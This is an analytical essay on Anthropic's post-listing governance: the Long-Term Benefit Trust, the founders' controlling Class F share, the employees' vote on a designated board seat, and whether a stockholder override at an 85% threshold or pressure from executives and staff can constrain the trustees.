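Seven people decide how the Founder LLC votes: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that the company left out Ben Mann, whom it often calls a co-founder. Mann has been at Anthropic since it began in January 2021, but the prospectus does not list him as a co-founder, so he is presumably eligible for the employees' Class E stock.

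Any four of the seven can decide how to cast the 50.1%. If no majority forms, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes favour a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes do too, so the ordinary stockholders in effect decide. Seven people voting yes or no cannot tie, so this can happen only if someone abstains or the group shrinks to an even number.

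Zinner puts Amazon's holding of Class N stock at 14.6% of the company and Google's at 13.4%. These shares become voting Class A stock if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so the number of voting shares could grow substantially. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund also holds Class N stock, about 847 million shares, so it cannot vote to defend the Trust.

### A controlled company

Nasdaq calls a company "controlled" when one person, group or organisation holds more than half of the voting power to elect directors. KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board.

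Most companies on Nasdaq must have a majority of independent directors, and those directors must choose board candidates and set executive pay. A controlled company need not follow these rules, although it still needs an independent audit committee. The usual reason for the exemption is that an owner with a majority can protect its own interests. At Anthropic, the owner with the majority is a trust that has no financial interest.

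The exemption, whose legal basis is the Trust's own power, allows an executive to sit on the board's nominating and governance committee. Anthropic has used it to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. She is the company's president, the chair of its board and one of the seven people who control the Class F share. The committee can refuse one of the directors the Trust chooses.

The trustees must also notify this committee before appointing a new trustee, according to Zinner. The existing trustees then decide by majority vote. Under the 2023 terms, they had to consult the directors and the chief executive, and it is unclear whether the notice replaces that duty or adds to it. Notice alone would be a lighter obligation, since the trustees would not have to ask for anyone's opinion.

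### How stockholders can now end the Trust

The terms for changing or ending the Trust are in three documents that Anthropic filed with its registration statement: the new certificate, the trust agreement (Exhibit 99.1) and the founders' agreement (Exhibit 99.2). The fullest press account of them comes from the technology news site TechCrunch, as summarised in 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. It gives two ways for the Trust to end:

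- Ordinary stockholders vote to end it, by 85%.
- The Trust itself decides to withdraw, and Anthropic's board approves.

The 85% threshold therefore seems to have stayed in place after the listing, although the only evidence is one second-hand report. The reported figure matches the overall vote the certificate had required since November 2025.

The other test in the old certificate, the three separate votes, seems to be gone. Two of those votes belonged to holders of preferred stock, and Anthropic's five current classes are all common stock. Stockholders have so lost what was often the easier route to an override, but the early investors have lost their veto over it.

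TechCrunch's account leaves one important point open, which is whether the Class F votes count towards the 85%.

The old wording of the overall vote covered all stock "entitled to vote generally". If Anthropic kept that phrase, the founders' votes count unless another clause excludes them, and the Class F share has more general votes than all the other shares together. On the other hand, 凤凰网 refers to "ordinary" stockholders, a term it uses elsewhere for people without special shares. But it mentions the 85% vote while describing the years after the founders' control ends, when there will be no Class F share to count. Stockholders may not even be able to use the override until then.

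If the Class F votes count, the founders can block any override, because everyone else together has only 49.9% of the votes. To carry out an override themselves, the founders also need 34.9 of those 49.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes.

If only Class A votes count, the result depends on the founders' share of the Class A stock. The Public Benefit Fund's 847 million shares were about 5% of the company, so there were about 17 billion shares before the sale and a little over 18 billion after it. Amazon, Google, the fund and the suppliers who bought stock alongside the public hold about a third of these as Class N, which leaves at most about 12 billion Class A shares. The founders own 1.7 billion, or roughly 14% of the Class A stock at least.

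The table applies this estimate to both possibilities.

| | If Class F votes count | If only Class A votes count |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' votes from the Class F share | 50.1% | None |
| Founders' votes from their own Class A shares | About 7% | About 14% |
| Can the founders block an override alone? | Yes | Almost: they need allies with about 1% more |
| Support the founders need from other Class A shares to override the trustees | About 65% | About 83% |
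| Can the other stockholders override the trustees against the founders' wishes? | No | Only if about 99% of their shares support it |

At present the founders can therefore protect the Trust on either reading if they stay united, although on the Class A reading they fall just short of a veto without extra votes, which they may well have. Rijo reports that two irrevocable proxies let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities. The founders' percentage would also be higher if other business partners hold much Class N stock from earlier deals, because that would leave fewer Class A shares.

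The two readings differ more if the founders turn against the trustees. If the Class F votes count, the founders need about two-thirds of the other Class A shares, which they might get by promising investors a more profitable company. If those votes don't count, they need about five-sixths. The old certificate measured the 85% against all the stock, not just the votes cast. If that is still the case and a fifth of the other Class A shares aren't voted, the founders would need about 81% of the rest with the Class F votes counted. Without them, the founders would fail even if everyone who voted supported them.

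If the founders deadlocked, the two readings would have almost the same effect. The Class F votes would divide in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so if 85% of the Class A votes favoured an override, 85% of the combined votes would too. A deadlock would therefore help investors who wanted to end the Trust, though they would still need a very large majority.

Whether stockholders also need 85% to amend the Trust depends on the wording of the trust agreement. TechCrunch describes only a vote to end the Trust. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the same procedures covered all material changes, and if that is still true, amendments that cut the number of trustees or take over their appointment need 85% too. A lower threshold for amendments would make the protection against termination much less useful, because stockholders could do nearly as much damage through those changes as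 by ending the Trust.

The September certificate did not let the trustees give up the Class T stock without the stockholders' approval. If the board's approval is now enough, stockholders have lost that safeguard. The trustees choose most of the board, so they could eventually elect directors who would let them give up the stock. Trustees who had come under management's influence could then end the Trust without investors' approval. TechCrunch's account may leave out other conditions, but on the terms it gives, the trustees have more power to dissolve the Trust than before the listing.

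### The seat that employees can decide

The listing also gave employees a say in who sits on the board. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that employees would receive a special class of stock to break ties on some corporate issues. This is the Class E stock, which, according to Rijo, employees lose if they join a competitor.

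One of the Trust's four board seats is a "designated" seat. According to 凤凰网, when the trustees choose a director for this seat, or try to remove that director without cause (that is, without an accusation of misconduct), the nominating committee can refuse to approve and send the question to the employees. The trustees can fill or empty the other three seats without the committee's approval.

The check covers only one of the seven board seats, that of the designated director. The Trust freely chooses three of the other directors and the founders choose the remaining three, so if each group votes together, the designated director casts the deciding vote.

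Suppose the trustees have lost confidence in the designated director, who has sided with management on several model releases. They want to elect an AI safety researcher instead.

1. The trustees put forward the researcher.
2. The nominating committee refuses to approve.
3. The employees vote. If they support the trustees, the researcher joins the board.
4. If they support the committee, the researcher does not. Under section 141 of the Delaware Code, a director normally stays until a successor is elected, so the old director keeps the seat.

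The trustees could try to remove the old director first, but the committee could put that to an employee vote too. The trustees could avoid the vote by proving misconduct, but siding with management is not misconduct. With the employees' support, a designated director could stay on the board for years after losing the trustees' confidence.

The trustees almost certainly agreed to the committee's right to refuse a director. Unlike the founders' new share, this right takes away part of the Trust's own power to elect directors, so adding it to the certificate very likely required the Trust's class vote. If the right is in the trust agreement instead, the trustees would have had to agree to it unless stockholders used the override, and nobody has reported that they did.

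There is a case for the check, because it gives the trustees a reason to choose someone the staff will respect and would stop a small group of badly chosen trustees from quickly taking over the company. Employees also know things that trustees don't, so someone who works on safety tests at Anthropic might judge a board candidate better than an economist or a diplomat could.

But employees, unlike trustees, have a financial interest. Many own Anthropic stock, and all work for the executives whom a new director might want to restrain. The employee vote could be a useful safeguard in a dispute about a candidate's competence, but it is less suited to a dispute about whether to delay a product that would raise the share price.

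The board still had one empty seat in late October, about five months after Jay Kreps left. The press accounts do not identify the designated seat. If it was the empty one, then by waiting until after the listing, the trustees gave up a chance to fill it without the committee's involvement.

### Can the founders and employees overrule the trustees?

Mowshowitz concluded from the registration statement that the founders, "with the employees", can overrule the Trust. They probably cannot do so through the override. Even if the Class F votes count, the founders would need the votes of about 65% of the Class A shares that belong to other people. Employees probably do not own that much of the stock, given how much the company has raised from outside investors.

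The designated seat fits his description better. The founders' side can object to the trustees' choice through the nominating committee, and the employees can then reject it. Together they can deny the Trust the fourth director it needs for a majority on the board.

The founders do not control this process alone, because the committee has to refuse first and Daniela Amodei is only one of its members. Under Delaware's default rules, the board decides who sits on its committees. With all four seats filled, the Class T directors could use their majority to appoint committee members who would approve the trustees' choices. They could not do so if the designated director sided with the founders, or if the designated director's seat were empty and the other six directors split evenly. The trustees therefore have a strong reason to keep that seat filled with someone they trust.

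"Overrule" also overstates the founders' and employees' power over the designated seat. They can block an appointment to the seat or a removal from it, but the press accounts don't say they can nominate their own candidate. They cannot remove Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell or Vas Narasimhan from the Trust's other seats (assuming none of them holds the designated one), and they cannot dismiss a trustee. If the seat is empty and the employees reject every candidate the trustees propose, it stays empty.

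That would leave three directors on each side. The Trust's three Class T directors could block the board from issuing new shares, approving a merger or proposing a change to the certificate, because each of these would need at least one of their votes. But management can do a great deal without a board vote, and the Class T directors would not have the majority needed to stop it.

The old certificate let the chief executive break a tie. If the new one does too, the founders would win most evenly split votes, and Mowshowitz's description would be close to the truth. Without the tie-break, the founders and employees together can stop the trustees from controlling the board but cannot control it themselves.

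Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who can say no when commercial pressure conflicts with the company's mission. Three united Class T directors can block a decision that needs the board's approval, at least if there is no casting vote against them. To block a decision that management can take by itself, they need the designated director. Choosing that director is therefore the trustees' most important choice, and the only one that employees can reject.

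### What happens when the founders leave

The founders' majority can end in two ways. According to Lichtenberg, the Class F share disappears once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. 凤凰网 reports that the founders can also choose to give up control ten years after the listing, which would be November 2036.

Five of the seven members would have to leave before the group's voting share ended automatically. Until then, each departure would give the remaining members more power. If only three were left, any two would be a majority and could presumably cast the group's 50.1% of the general vote. If Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings, were among the three, they could together decide every general stockholder vote and choose three directors.

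Dina reports that the founders can name successors confidentially and in ranked order. If a successor counts as one of the three members the Founder LLC needs, the Class F share could outlast all seven founders, and investors might not know who would control it next. In Lichtenberg's account, only the original seven count, which would rule that out. Whether successors count depends on the wording of the founders' agreement, and the answer could change how long the share lasts by decades.

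Once the share is gone, Class A stockholders will elect the three directors whom the founders now choose. Mowshowitz expects the Trust "will run Anthropic once enough founders leave". This is plausible for the board, because the trustees would still choose four of the seven directors, and thousands of investors would elect the other three instead of one organised group. However, the trustees would still not manage the company, and nothing in the press accounts suggests that employees would lose their vote on the designated seat.

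The Trust would also lose its best protection against an override. No single group would have 50.1% of the votes, and the founders' shares would protect the Trust less as the founders gave them away. If each founder kept only a fifth of their current holding, their combined share of Class A votes would fall from 14% to about 3%. The charities that received the shares might be just as loyal to the Trust, or Dario Amodei might continue to vote some of the charities' stock, but neither is certain.

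Stockholders would still need 85%, which is very hard to reach in a large public company. If the threshold counted all the stock and only 80% of shares were voted, even a unanimous vote would fail. Large fund managers would also matter more, because a few of them together commonly own over 15% of a big American company and could block an override by voting against it or not voting.

An unaffiliated investor could also gain a veto by buying Amazon's whole stake, because the stock would become Class A and carry votes. On the estimate above, the buyer would have about 18% of the Class A votes, enough to block an override. That would help the Trust only if the buyer wanted to keep the Trust. The conversion would also dilute everyone else's votes, including those of the Trust's supporters.

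### Slower elections

When the Class F share disappears, the whole board will also change to staggered terms. KSL reports that the directors will be split into three groups of similar size and serve three-year terms. Companies once adopted such boards to slow hostile takeovers, but many have since returned to electing every director each year because investors wanted more influence over pay and strategy.

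Suppose a buyer acquires 60% of the Class A stock after the founders have gone. If directors' terms were not staggered, it could elect all three general directors at the next annual meeting. Staggered terms might make that take up to three years, if one of those seats comes up each year. Either way, the buyer would have elected only three of the seven directors, and 60% is far too little for an override. Staggered terms therefore add little to the protection the Trust already provides while it exists.

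They matter much more if the Trust ends. The same buyer could then hope to elect all seven directors, but with two or three seats open each year, it would need at least two annual elections to gain a majority. This would give the old board time to look for another buyer or persuade the remaining stockholders to resist.

Staggered terms may also make it harder for the trustees to replace the directors they elect. Annual elections let them replace a director who disappoints them within a year, but with three-year terms they may have to wait much longer or remove the director. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove members of a staggered board only for cause. A certificate of incorporation can make an exception, and Anthropic writes in its registration statement that the Trust "generally" has the authority to remove Class T directors. If there is no exception for the period after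 the founders leave, the trustees will lose much of their influence over directors just as they become the most powerful group of stockholders.

### If the Class T share leaves the Trust

The Class T share has no expiry date, but Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the Trust might stop owning it. KSL quotes the company as aiming to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the share's new owner had no duty to Anthropic's mission, directors would have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose".

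This protects the mission less than the Trust does. Trustees must use their powers for the mission, but a new owner not bound by the trust agreement would have no such duty. If the share kept its voting rights, that owner could choose directors who gave safety as little weight as the law allowed. Those directors would still have the balancing duty, but it is hard to enforce.

A transfer would also take the power to choose the board's majority away from people with no financial stake in the company. The share earns nothing, but an investor might pay billions of dollars for it because its holder could choose most of the directors of a company worth about $1.5 trillion. The ease of transferring the share therefore matters as much as the 85% threshold. The trustees' right to advance notice of large share transfers would not protect against a sale by the trustees themselves.

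If the Class F and Class T shares both cease to exist, ordinary stockholders will control the company, as 凤凰网 notes. Anthropic would still be a public benefit corporation, but Delaware companies can now give up that status through an ordinary amendment, unless their certificate sets a higher threshold. A board elected entirely by investors could propose such an amendment, and investors could approve it.

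## Does a possible stockholder override leave the Trust powerless?

No stockholder vote to override the trustees is publicly known. In 2024 Stein-Perlman argued that the trustees might lack independence anyway, because the possibility of such a vote could be enough to keep them in line. He made the argument in a few sentences on AI Lab Watch, his website about AI companies. Set out in steps, it runs like this:

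1. A large enough majority of stockholders can change or end the Trust without the trustees' consent.
2. Stockholders would do so if the Trust cost them enough.
3. The trustees know this.
4. The trustees will therefore avoid anything that stockholders strongly oppose, even if nobody ever calls a vote.

Stein-Perlman wrote that public information was consistent with a Trust "quite subordinate to stockholders", and that Anthropic had not shown the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked, but he did not claim to have proved that the Trust was powerless. He said that for the Trust to be a strong check, stockholders would need to have much less power over it than they might have, or use their power with great restraint, and the trustees would need to know this. Their knowledge matters because trustees who overestimate the danger of an override will hold back as much as if the danger were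 real.

He grew more suspicious because Anthropic did not publish the voting thresholds, though it knew outsiders needed them to judge the Trust. He could hardly imagine a reason for this except that the terms were weak and would make Anthropic look bad.

### How hard it is to gather the votes

Only a very large group of stockholders acting together can override the Trust. Stein-Perlman worried that Amazon and Google might control enough stock to make a supermajority easy to reach, but their shares turned out to carry no general voting rights.

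A high threshold also changes whose opinion decides the vote. If votes are ordered from most hostile to the trustees to most sympathetic, an ordinary majority vote depends on the stockholder in the middle, while an 85% vote depends on the one 85% of the way along. An override can therefore fail even if the typical investor strongly opposes the trustees, because it also needs votes from stockholders who are fairly sympathetic to them.

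Some stockholders may also share the Trust's aims. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, note that the seven co-founders each seemed to own slightly less than 2% of Anthropic early that year. If the founders were willing to give up some of their returns, an override would be harder for other investors, or even impossible. It would probably have been impossible under the thresholds then in the certificate, because the founders together held about 13% of the company, and so much of the rest was non-voting stock that their share of the votes was very likely above 15%.

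Organising a vote also takes time. While Anthropic was private, a few dozen investors could perhaps have signed a consent within days. Now anyone seeking public stockholders' votes must normally file documents with the securities regulator and campaign openly for weeks or months. The board may also decline to call a special meeting, and under Delaware's default rules stockholders can call one themselves only if the company's governing documents allow it.

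Publicity may deter stockholders more than the delay does. Fried and Reiter think that even investors who strongly opposed the trustees might hold back for fear of public criticism or government intervention. If investors tried to dismiss the trustees for opposing a dangerous product, they would alert regulators that Anthropic's own trustees thought it was dangerous.

These obstacles make an override unlikely in an ordinary year, but it is less clear whether they would prevent one if a great deal of money were at stake.

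### When an override is worth the trouble

As a rough rule, stockholders will override the trustees when they expect the override to prevent more in further losses from the trustees' action than the vote would cost to organise.

Suppose a campaign costs $200 million and has a one in four chance of success. An investor with 1% of a company worth $1.5 trillion owns $15 billion of stock, and would expect to profit from funding the campaign alone if success would raise the value of that stock by a little over 5%. A dispute about halting all new models for a year could easily affect the stock's value by more than that, but a dispute about delaying one product for a few weeks probably would not.

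The cost of a campaign to override the Trust grows much more slowly than the amount at stake. The threat of an override is therefore weakest in small disputes, where Anthropic never expected the Trust to intervene, and strongest in the extreme cases that Anthropic created the Trust to handle.

Fried and Reiter disagree with this last point. They argue that a supermajority is unlikely to strongly oppose the trustees' side "when humanity is actually at risk", since a catastrophe would hurt investors too, and that investors are most likely to act when the Trust's directors are being unreasonable.

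Whether this is reassuring depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose releasing a new model would add $150 billion to Anthropic's value but might cause a disaster that destroyed the $1.5 trillion company and cost everyone else $15 trillion.

| Chance of disaster | Expected result of release for stockholders | Expected result for stockholders and everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Gain of $142.5 billion | Gain of $67.5 billion |
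| 3% | Gain of $105 billion | Loss of $345 billion |
| 12% | Loss of $30 billion | Loss of $1,830 billion |

If the chance of disaster is 12%, Fried and Reiter are right. Stockholders would also want to stop the release, but so would an ordinary board that cared only about profit, so the Trust would add little. At 3%, the trustees should stop the release for the public's sake, but doing so would cost stockholders an expected $105 billion. In this example, the interests of stockholders and the public conflict whenever the chance of disaster is between about 0.9% and 10%, and investors then have a strong financial reason to override the Trust. Anthropic gave this problem of externalities as its reason for creating the Trust.

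Some real investors would have more reason to be cautious than the ones in the table. A large fund manager, for example, owns shares in thousands of companies and would bear part of the $15 trillion loss. But nobody would know that the chance was 3%. The trustees might put it at 10% and investors at 0.1%, and people who stand to make money from a release will find the lower figure easier to believe.

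Competition makes the conflict worse. Fried and Reiter argue that if only one or two AI companies have such guardians, other companies will rush to take the profitable opportunities the guardians give up. The public then gains less from the trustees' caution, and Anthropic's stockholders lose more.

A takeover offer could also unite stockholders against the trustees. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's bid, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Anthropic's directors could refuse a similar bid, because a public benefit corporation can consider more than the price. But the bidder could then make its offer conditional on stockholders first ending the Trust. If Anthropic were valued at $1.5 trillion,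 a 40% premium would be $600 billion. Very few bidders could pay that, but it would give almost every stockholder the same reason to vote for an override.

### What trustees and directors could do before a vote

The trustees may not back down just because stockholders could outvote them. The directors they elect can act long before a vote takes place.

Suppose the Trust has filled all four of its board seats, and those directors vote to hold back a model. Investors immediately start a campaign to override the Trust and win two months later. In the meantime, the directors could have hired outside experts to test the model, warned governments about the results and replaced the chief executive. A new board could immediately release the model and bring back the chief executive, but governments would already know about the test results.

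An override is therefore much more effective against a lasting policy, such as a long pause in training, than against something the directors have already finished. The trustees have the most freedom when one quick act is enough to protect the public.

The directors could not use those two months to make themselves impossible to remove. A board majority can issue new shares, for example, but Delaware courts are suspicious of directors who do so mainly to defeat a stockholder vote.

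The trustees have little to lose personally. They own no stock, they have other careers, and a trustee whom investors dismissed for opposing a dangerous release might leave with a better reputation. They have a more respectable reason than self-interest to back down in a doubtful case, which is to preserve the Trust so that it can act in a clearer and more important one later.

Trustees who follow this reasoning could save their power for too long, because a more important case may always lie ahead. The reasoning also fails once they believe that the decision in front of them is the most important they will ever face, since they then have nothing to save their power for. Stein-Perlman's argument is therefore more convincing for a series of moderately risky releases than for one that the trustees think could be catastrophic.

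In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried says that if investors really dislike what the trustees are planning, "I expect the guardians will back off". He adds that the trustees can still use their power to push the company in a certain direction, as long as they do not go too far.

Even on Fried's account, the Trust has real but limited power, because its trustees can make investors accept moderate losses, though not enormous ones. With an 85% threshold for an override, the trustees can impose much larger losses than they could if a simple majority were enough.

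### The case for a "kill switch"

Fried and Stein-Perlman largely agree on how the threat works, but Fried and Reiter, both legal scholars at Harvard, conclude that the override strengthens Anthropic's design, whereas the headline of Gioino's article makes it look like a defect. Fried and Reiter call the override a "kill switch" and accept that it also makes the trustees less able to achieve their mission.

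Their paper is about companies that raise money from profit-seeking investors and then let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up. The usual criticism is that such guardians will do too little, because investors, partners and staff will wear them down. Fried and Reiter quote Roberto Tallarita, another Harvard law professor, who wrote that even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive". (Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, later interviewed him about what could make Anthropic's safety commitments last.)

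Fried and Reiter add that guardians may do too much. Guardians are "agents without principals", answerable only to themselves, and nobody can design a pay scheme that rewards them for benefiting humanity. They may therefore both hurt investors and damage their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "Ben & Jerry's risk".

The name comes from the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about twenty years the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021, the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts, lawsuits and sales of Unilever securities by several American states followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever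 gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls, so the directors' decision brought about what they had wanted to stop.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where a nonprofit board tried to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, apparently in part over safety. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned, all but one of the original directors left the board, and several of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start companies that could compete with OpenAI.

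The paper judges Anthropic's arrangement less risky than OpenAI's for three main reasons. First, OpenAI's directors must ignore profit when deciding questions of safety and security, whereas Anthropic's trustees and directors never have to. Second, OpenAI's controlling foundation can appoint the whole board and veto certain decisions, while Anthropic's Trust elects only a majority of the board and has no comparable veto. Third, Anthropic's stockholders can remove the guardians, which Fried and Reiter think is the most important difference.

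Their two failures are weaker evidence for a kill switch than they first appear.

At OpenAI, the employees defeated the board within days by threatening to leave. A stockholder vote could not have worked faster, although the threat of one might have made the directors more careful beforehand. At Ben & Jerry's, Unilever was the sole owner, so a kill switch would have let one company dismiss the guardians whenever it liked. Anthropic's override, by contrast, requires a great many investors to agree. The two cases also don't show how often guardians go wrong, because the paper finds only three companies with this kind of conflict, including Anthropic.

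Fried and Reiter say they do not know why Anthropic has avoided a public crisis. It might be the company's youth, the people involved, the trustees' limited powers or the kill switch. They are nevertheless confident that the kill switch makes a crisis much less likely. This is plausible, but trustees who never dared to oppose investors would avoid a crisis too, so we can't tell from the absence of open conflict whether the trustees are behaving well or are just timid.

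They predict that few other companies will adopt guardians whom investors cannot remove. Gioino points out that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who both left OpenAI, founded companies without any guardians. If investors refuse to buy into a company with a completely independent trust, the realistic alternative to a Trust with an override may be having no Trust.

### Repairing the Trust and capturing it

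Anthropic defends the override as a way to correct a faulty design, and Morley and colleagues defend it as protection against the trustees themselves.

The courts could not provide the same protection, because they rarely interfere with trustees who follow the rules but use poor judgement. Suppose the trustees sincerely came to believe that Anthropic should stop making AI models and publish everything it knows, including how to build dangerous ones, and elected directors who agreed. A lawsuit might fail if the trustees could show that they had weighed profit and the public benefit. Without an override, five people who choose their own successors could keep control of a trillion-dollar company for decades.

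Stein-Perlman accepted part of this. He wrote that he did not claim "maximizing the Trust's power is correct", and that other groups should perhaps be able to intervene if the Trust collapses or does something illegitimate. He also allowed that such a power might exist only to appease investors.

Stockholders do not have to prove that the trustees made a mistake in order to override them. They need 85% of the votes to dismiss trustees, whether those trustees have gone badly wrong or have correctly stopped a profitable but dangerous product. The high threshold gives good decisions some protection, because a really bad decision should unite more stockholders than a good but expensive one. But stockholders judge a decision mainly by how it affects them, so a good decision that costs them a lot of money could still lead them to dismiss the trustees.

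Other designs could separate the two uses better. According to Fried and Reiter, the holders of two-thirds of OpenAI's other shares can remove up to a third of its directors within twelve months, but not the foundation that appoints those directors. A similar rule at Anthropic would let investors remove an unreasonable director without dismantling the whole arrangement.

Anthropic could also make an override take effect only after a delay of six months or a year. Stockholders could still fix a flaw in the Trust's design, since it would usually still be there a year later. They would find it much harder to force the release of a particular model, because the model might lose its commercial advantage before the override took effect. But bad trustees would also stay in office during the delay, so the rule might need an exception for fraud or other serious misconduct.

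### The dispute over secrecy

For three years, outsiders argued about the override without seeing the agreement that contained it. Stein-Perlman objected more to this secrecy than to the override. He asked Anthropic to publish how the Trust could change, promise to announce any changes, and explain what was happening with the Trust. He suggested that if the full agreement was too sensitive to publish, the company could release only the percentages, or let an auditor read the agreement and publish an impression of it.

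One reader of his post went further and thought that few governance structures work well and that outsiders usually can't tell which ones do, so people should expect a structure to be mediocre until they see substantial evidence otherwise. Another reader replied that a structure can be ineffective by design or in practice. Publishing the agreement could show whether the design gave the trustees any real power, but not whether they would use it.

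The certificate Stein-Perlman obtained in June 2024 gave his suspicion some support, because one of its tests for changing the Trust's stock was easy to meet until November 2025. But in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* he reported no major problems and called the absence of bad news "a small positive update".

There are also innocent explanations for Anthropic's silence. Private companies rarely publish their agreements with investors, and a company that wanted to hide its thresholds would be unlikely to put them in a certificate that anyone can order from the state. These points better explain why Anthropic did not volunteer the documents in 2023 than why it kept refusing after people asked for specific figures. By then it was using the Trust as evidence that the public could rely on the company, and it could easily have backed up that claim.

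The trust agreement stayed private for two more years. In May 2026 Fried and Reiter could still only call the required majority "unspecified". On 7 October loops urged Anthropic to publish the agreement immediately, although he thought it would be "not that bad" if the company waited a month or two for the listing. Two weeks later Francis pointed out in Bilanz that Anthropic's executives were trying to attract stock market investors while the Trust's terms remained largely hidden.

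Francis's article also shows that secrecy could make the Trust look stronger than it was. He wrote that the Trust could block important decisions, although it has no general veto. His readers and those of Stein-Perlman's post could therefore come away with opposite impressions of the Trust's power.

Anthropic filed the agreement on 26 October, four days after Bilanz published the article. A company that sells shares to the public must file the documents that define its stockholders' rights, so the filing is weak evidence that the criticism persuaded Anthropic to release the agreement. It also doesn't fully settle whether the earlier terms were embarrassing, because Anthropic rewrote much of its structure for the listing. The reported threshold for ending the Trust, 85%, matches the one Stein-Perlman found in the certificate, which counts against his guess that the hidden threshold was low.

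The listing dealt with much of the rest of his complaint. Listed companies must announce new directors and departures, and promptly report changes to their certificates and material changes to stockholders' rights. So stockholders could no longer remove the trustees' powers without public disclosure, as they might have done while the company was private.

### What changes when founders hold most of the votes

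The published terms confirm the first step of Stein-Perlman's argument, that stockholders can end the Trust without the trustees' consent. The second step is less likely to happen as he imagined it, with investors acting on their own, because the founders can now block an override or nearly can.

The listing diluted the founders' ownership, but the Class F share more than made up for the lost votes on general matters. Fried and Reiter had written in May that a listing would presumably dilute the founders and make it harder for them to frustrate an override.

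The new investors also knew about the Trust when they bought their shares, so people who strongly objected to it could stay away. This should make Anthropic's stockholders somewhat more tolerant of the Trust. The effect may be small if Mowshowitz is right that the registration statement plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to "pay real costs for safety". Investors who thought they were buying shares in a normal technology company may be less tolerant if the trustees ever impose those costs.

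The founders' votes do not dispose of the argument, but they change whom the trustees have to worry about. A version that fits the new terms would be:

1. Stockholders are unlikely to override the trustees unless the founders agree.
2. The founders include the chief executive and the president, whom the trustees' directors are supposed to oversee.
3. The trustees know that they depend on the founders for protection from other investors.
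4. The trustees will therefore avoid anything that the founders and most investors both strongly oppose.

Suppose investors want to release a model, and the founders and trustees both want to wait. The founders can protect the Trust from an override, but the Trust is hardly needed, because the company's own leaders already want to be careful. If the founders also want the release and only the trustees want to wait, the founders have no reason to protect the Trust, and most investors probably agree with them. The founders' votes therefore protect the trustees least when the trustees are trying to restrain management.

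Even then, an override would not be easy, because the founders would need the support of most of the other Class A shares. They might also disagree among themselves. Or they might keep the Trust even after losing a dispute with the trustees, since they created it and have promised to give away most of their wealth. KSL quotes Anthropic's description of the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true, but Anthropic created the Trust because it thought the mission also needed guardians with no money at stake, and the founders have billions of dollars in the company.

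Stein-Perlman's original argument could become relevant again once enough founders have left and their special share has disappeared, because the founders would then no longer protect the trustees from ordinary investors.

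## Pressure from executives, staff and large investors without any amendment

People who lack the votes for an override can still discourage the trustees from using their powers, without changing the trust agreement or the certificate or removing any trustee. If the directors the trustees elect delay a model or dismiss an executive, Anthropic could lose leaders, staff, funding or computing capacity.

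This kind of pressure can work even on trustees who own no stock and are indifferent to the share price, because they care about Anthropic's mission and a company that has lost half its researchers can do little to advance it. If the trustees expect those researchers to join a less careful competitor, they may decide that allowing a risky release would do less harm than stopping it.

### Executives

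Dario and Daniela Amodei sit on the board that oversees them, and Daniela chairs it. Normally, the chair sets the agenda and executives prepare the papers that directors read before a meeting. A Class T director who doubts a safety test will therefore often start from management's description of it.

The founders also have more standing with staff than any trustee or outside director, since they started the company and hired its first employees. If they told the staff that the trustees had misunderstood a technical question, most people would probably believe them. The Trust has no specialist in AI safety who could answer with equal authority.

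The founders can also threaten to resign. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. They would presumably keep these shares if they left, but their departure would probably lower the share price, and a 25% fall would cost each of them about $5 billion. Charities would bear most of that loss because the founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, so it is a weaker deterrent than its size suggests.

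The Class T directors have some ways to resist. KSL reports that Reed Hastings is the board's lead independent director, a role that usually includes running meetings without executives present. Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan make up the safety and risk committee, so they can question the safety staff directly. A public quarrel would also hurt the founders, because Anthropic cites the Trust as a reason to believe its promises.

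### Employees

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back four days later under pressure from staff and investors. Stokel-Walker notes, however, that an independent review blamed the dismissal on a breakdown in trust, not on safety concerns.

Staff can put pressure on the board without any amendment because the board can't make them stay. A few hundred researchers and engineers could nearly halt work on new models by leaving, even if they owned almost no stock. Competitors would hire many of them within days.

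The listing made it easier in one way for employees to leave, because they can sell vested shares on the market once any initial ban on sales ends. Employees of a private company often have to wait for it to arrange a sale. But Anthropic's employees lose their Class E stock, and with it their vote on the designated director, if they join a competitor.

Employees leaving en masse would also need somewhere to go. Google has its own AI laboratory and enough computing power to employ a large group, but it owns 13.4% of Anthropic. That stake was worth about $200 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and Google would damage it by hiring away much of the company's staff. Other competitors own no such stake, though they might find it harder to absorb thousands of people at once.

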